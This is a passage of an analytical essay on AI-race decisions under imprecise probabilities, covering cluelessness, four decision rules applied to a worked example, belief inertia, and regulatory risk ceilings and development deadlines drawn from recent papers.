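Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, was among those who found this gap in the argument. Elga (2012) revisited the original claim about the worst-case rule in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he conceded the point. Bradley and Steele (2014) go further in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

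The two bets give anyone who uses probability ranges a good reason to plan several decisions together, but they are a weaker reason to think that the evidence about AI races supports a single probability.

### When even the sign is unclear

Cluelessness is the worry that an act's long-run effects are so unclear that nobody can tell whether it does more good than harm. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates a harmless kind from a troubling one. Helping someone across a road is an example of the harmless kind. It slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of them might become a dictator, but refusing to help could lead to a dictator in the same way, so these possibilities cancel out in expected value.

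In the troubling cases, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is distributing malaria bed nets. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, with nothing to make them cancel. Joining an AI race looks like this kind of case, since rivals may copy a careful developer's safety methods but may also speed up because of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

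Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person has a set of probability assignments, and which act is best depends on which assignment is used. Being clueless is then different from thinking that two acts are equally good. If joining and staying out were exactly tied, any small improvement to joining would make it the better choice. But if joining could change the chance of a safe outcome by anything from −0.06 to +0.18, an improvement of 0.01 would shift the range to −0.05 to +0.19, and it would still be unclear whether joining raises or lowers that chance.

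It is less clear what such a person may do. On a liberal view, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so the developer may join or stay out. On a restrictive view, an act is permissible only if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every probability, so neither is permissible. Greaves thinks a third view, that there is no definite answer about which acts are permissible, best explains why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. But she also notes that decisions about going to war and choosing a degree have much the same structure, and most people choose a degree without feeling paralyzed.

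*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defends the much stronger conclusion that impartial concern for all the consequences of our acts cannot justify preferring any act to any other. The paper argues that such a preference requires some reason to expect one act to have better total consequences than another, and that we never have such a reason because our understanding of those consequences is too coarse and leaves out too many possibilities.

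One objection is that the effects nobody has thought of should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one of them would change what we expect of the others, so we have no reason to assume they balance perfectly. Another objection is that people's guesses only have to be slightly better than chance. The reply is that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about the entire future are even that good, and those guesses may depend on something other than the truth, such as which ideas people find interesting.

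The argument is more convincing about the entire future than about one race. A developer can learn something about whether joining makes a catastrophe more likely by comparing its system with its rivals' and seeing whether they adopt its methods. It has no similar evidence about the next million years. DiGiovanni also holds that people still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

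### Four rules for choosing

Decision rules turn a range of possible results into a choice. The table applies four of them to the worked example, with rival systems' chance of being safe fixed at 60 percent. Every row except the last shows the change in the chance of a safe outcome.

| Rule | Figure compared | Joining | Staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with one best guess | Gain at the best guess | +0.02 | 0 | Join |
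| Maximize the worst expected value | Lowest gain in the range | −0.06 | 0 | Stay out |
| Minimize the largest regret | Most the developer could lose by choosing wrongly | 0.06 | 0.18 | Join |
| Robust decision-making | Share of cases in which the option does acceptably | 82% | 57% | Join |

Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. The developer's regret is 0.06 if it joins and the worst case is true, and 0.18 if it stays out and the best case is true.

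With only two options, the regret rule's answer depends only on the ends of the range, so an analyst can change it by adding one far-fetched case. If the harm from hurry could reach 0.20 instead of 0.06, for example, the largest regret from joining would be 0.20, and the developer would stay out, however unlikely that much harm was.

The worst-case rule uses even less of the range, because it ignores the possible gains. It also favors whichever option the developer knows more about. In the table, the developer knows the chance of safety if it stays out but not the effect of joining, so the rule favors staying out. Now suppose a developer is already racing and is sure that the present chance of a safe outcome is 62 percent. With the same range of effects, leaving would put that chance between 44 and 68 percent, so the rule favors staying in the race. The best guess and the regret rule favor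 taking part in both situations.

Robust decision-making looks for options that are acceptable in many possible futures. In the table, an option is acceptable if it comes within 0.02 of the better one. The shares are calculated over all combinations of the inputs within their ranges. They are not probabilities, and they depend on what counts as acceptable. If an option is instead acceptable only when it doesn't make the world less safe, staying out always passes and joining fails in 37 percent of cases.

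The analyst can then look at where an option fails and try to improve it. For example, the developer might join only after outside tests show a large safety gap.

### When the rules disagree

Three rules favor joining and one favors staying out, but that majority does not settle the choice. The rules all use the same ranges, so they are not independent evidence, and someone could easily invent more on either side.

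The disagreement shows that the estimate alone cannot settle whether to join. The developer must also decide how to treat unknown odds. If it joins, it should therefore say that it is relying on its best guess, or that it worries more about missing a large gain than about causing a smaller loss. It shouldn't say that the analysis showed joining to be safer. Other people share the consequences, so they have reason to ask why the developer's attitude to unknown odds should decide the matter.

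Better evidence can make the choice of rule unimportant. Suppose evidence showed that the developer had at least a 30 percent chance of finishing first and a safety gap of at least 0.25. The developer's wins would then add at least 0.075 to the chance of a safe outcome, which is more than the greatest harm from hurry in the example, 0.06. Joining would help in every remaining case, so the developer would join under all four rules.

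A developer could also join on trial, learn its chance of winning, its safety gap and the harm from hurry, and then leave if that would be better. Suppose that a third of the harm from hurry remains if it leaves.

| | Average gain | Worst gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Join for good | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Join on trial | 0.024 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The trial has the highest average gain and by far the smallest regret. Someone following the worst-case rule would still stay out, but with much less reason to. The trial's advantage depends on the developer being willing to leave, which may be hard once it has investors and customers. It also depends on rivals slowing down again after the developer leaves. If they kept up the faster pace, leaving would undo none of the harm.

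### Going slowly, checking first and making conditions

Going slowly can preserve the choice to stop. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that nobody can scale back once it is in use. People learn about its dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up risks permanent harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

In the model, a regulator does not know what the company has learned, or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator limits how fast the company can scale up the technology to the speed it would choose itself, given what it knows, and changes the limit as evidence arrives. The company is free to go slower, and might do so if it knows something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the company gains more from success or suffers less from failure than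 society does. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies the case where learning comes only from development, and finds that a fixed tax on research up to a hard limit also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Some other policies can do extremely badly if the company learns in an unfavorable way. Neither result includes a rival. A developer that imposed a speed limit on itself could still choose to stop later, but might lose the race in the meantime.

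How much it helps to gather information before deciding depends on the decision rule. A developer that uses its best guess needs to learn only whether its safety gap is above the break-even value of 0.12, and the regret rule gives the same threshold. But a developer using the worst-case rule would stay out even if it learned that the gap was 0.40, because joining could still lose 0.04 if it had little chance of winning and caused a lot of hurry. It would also have to learn its chance of winning, and would then join in about a third of cases.

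Information may also fail to narrow a very wide range. Suppose a developer thinks the chance that a system is dangerous is between 1 and 99 percent, and then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the system is dangerous. The range becomes about 3 to 99.7 percent. A range from 0 to 100 percent would not change, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. A developer therefore has to rule out the most extreme probabilities at the start to learn anything from tests.

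New information can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose somebody writes a true statement on the heads side of a fair coin and its opposite on the tails side, covers the markings that show which side is which, and tosses it. The coin lands with statement X facing up, so it landed heads only if X is true. If you have no idea whether X is true, your probability of heads widens from exactly 50 percent to the whole range between 0 and 100 percent. Philosophers call this dilation, and it casts doubt on the usual result that free information is worth having.

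A developer can also make its commitment depend on what its rivals do. In the build-or-pause game where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer facing a 20 percent risk should pause only if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If it can instead promise to pause when the rival does, and can check what the rival has done before acting, it no longer needs to estimate the rival's intentions. Keeping the promise is better than building at any risk above the game's 10 percent crossover, so someone who puts the risk at 12 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent can both support the promise, but someone who puts it at 2 percent would not.

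### Promising a risk ceiling or a deadline

A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and a development deadline limits how many months late a developer may reach any level of capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator needs only a lower limit on that productivity, not the probability of each value above it.

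Gan's example again has an 18-month takeoff period with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The ceiling on the three companies' combined hazard is 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times.

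Gan measures the productivity of safety research against a value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would halve that hazard every 2.9 months and would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57, no policy can guarantee both promises if productivity might be below 57 percent of the fitted value.

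Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy can guarantee them from 69 percent upward. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then develops its models at the original pace, one year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so keeping the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to more safety research. Gan does not know whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent.

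| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Cheapest way to keep both promises | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of services to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the fitted value | Impossible | | |
| 69% | A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power on safety | 8% | 4.1% |

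The last two rows give the cheapest versions of learn-then-replay, but another policy might cost less. In the 69 percent case, customers get no services for 30 months, which a company would find very hard to accept.

People who disagree about the overall risk can still use these limits on productivity. Gan reran the example with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion to the hazard, and the limits stayed the same. The limits depend much more on whether early safety research still protects later, stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost, learn-then-replay needs productivity above the fitted value.

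A regulator that guarantees only a ceiling on risk or only a schedule has to let the other vary. If it sets only the ceiling, the delay grows when safety research is less productive than expected. In one of Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power keep the dates predictable but let the risk vary. One such rule delays the end of the takeoff period by a year, and if safety research achieved nothing, the longer exposure would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

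The ceiling is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The simulated risk is only 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on the total hazard would be a clearer guarantee.

A single company would find both promises harder to keep, because the leading US companies are only a few months apart. Gan's formulas imply that, with a three-month deadline and the same ceiling, no policy works below 82 percent of the fitted productivity, and learn-then-replay needs 111 percent. A company with a short lead could therefore promise a ceiling or a deadline, but could promise both only if its safety research were unusually productive.

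Nobody has measured that productivity in terms of hazard. To enforce a ceiling, outside assessors would also have to estimate each month's hazard, again without a base rate.
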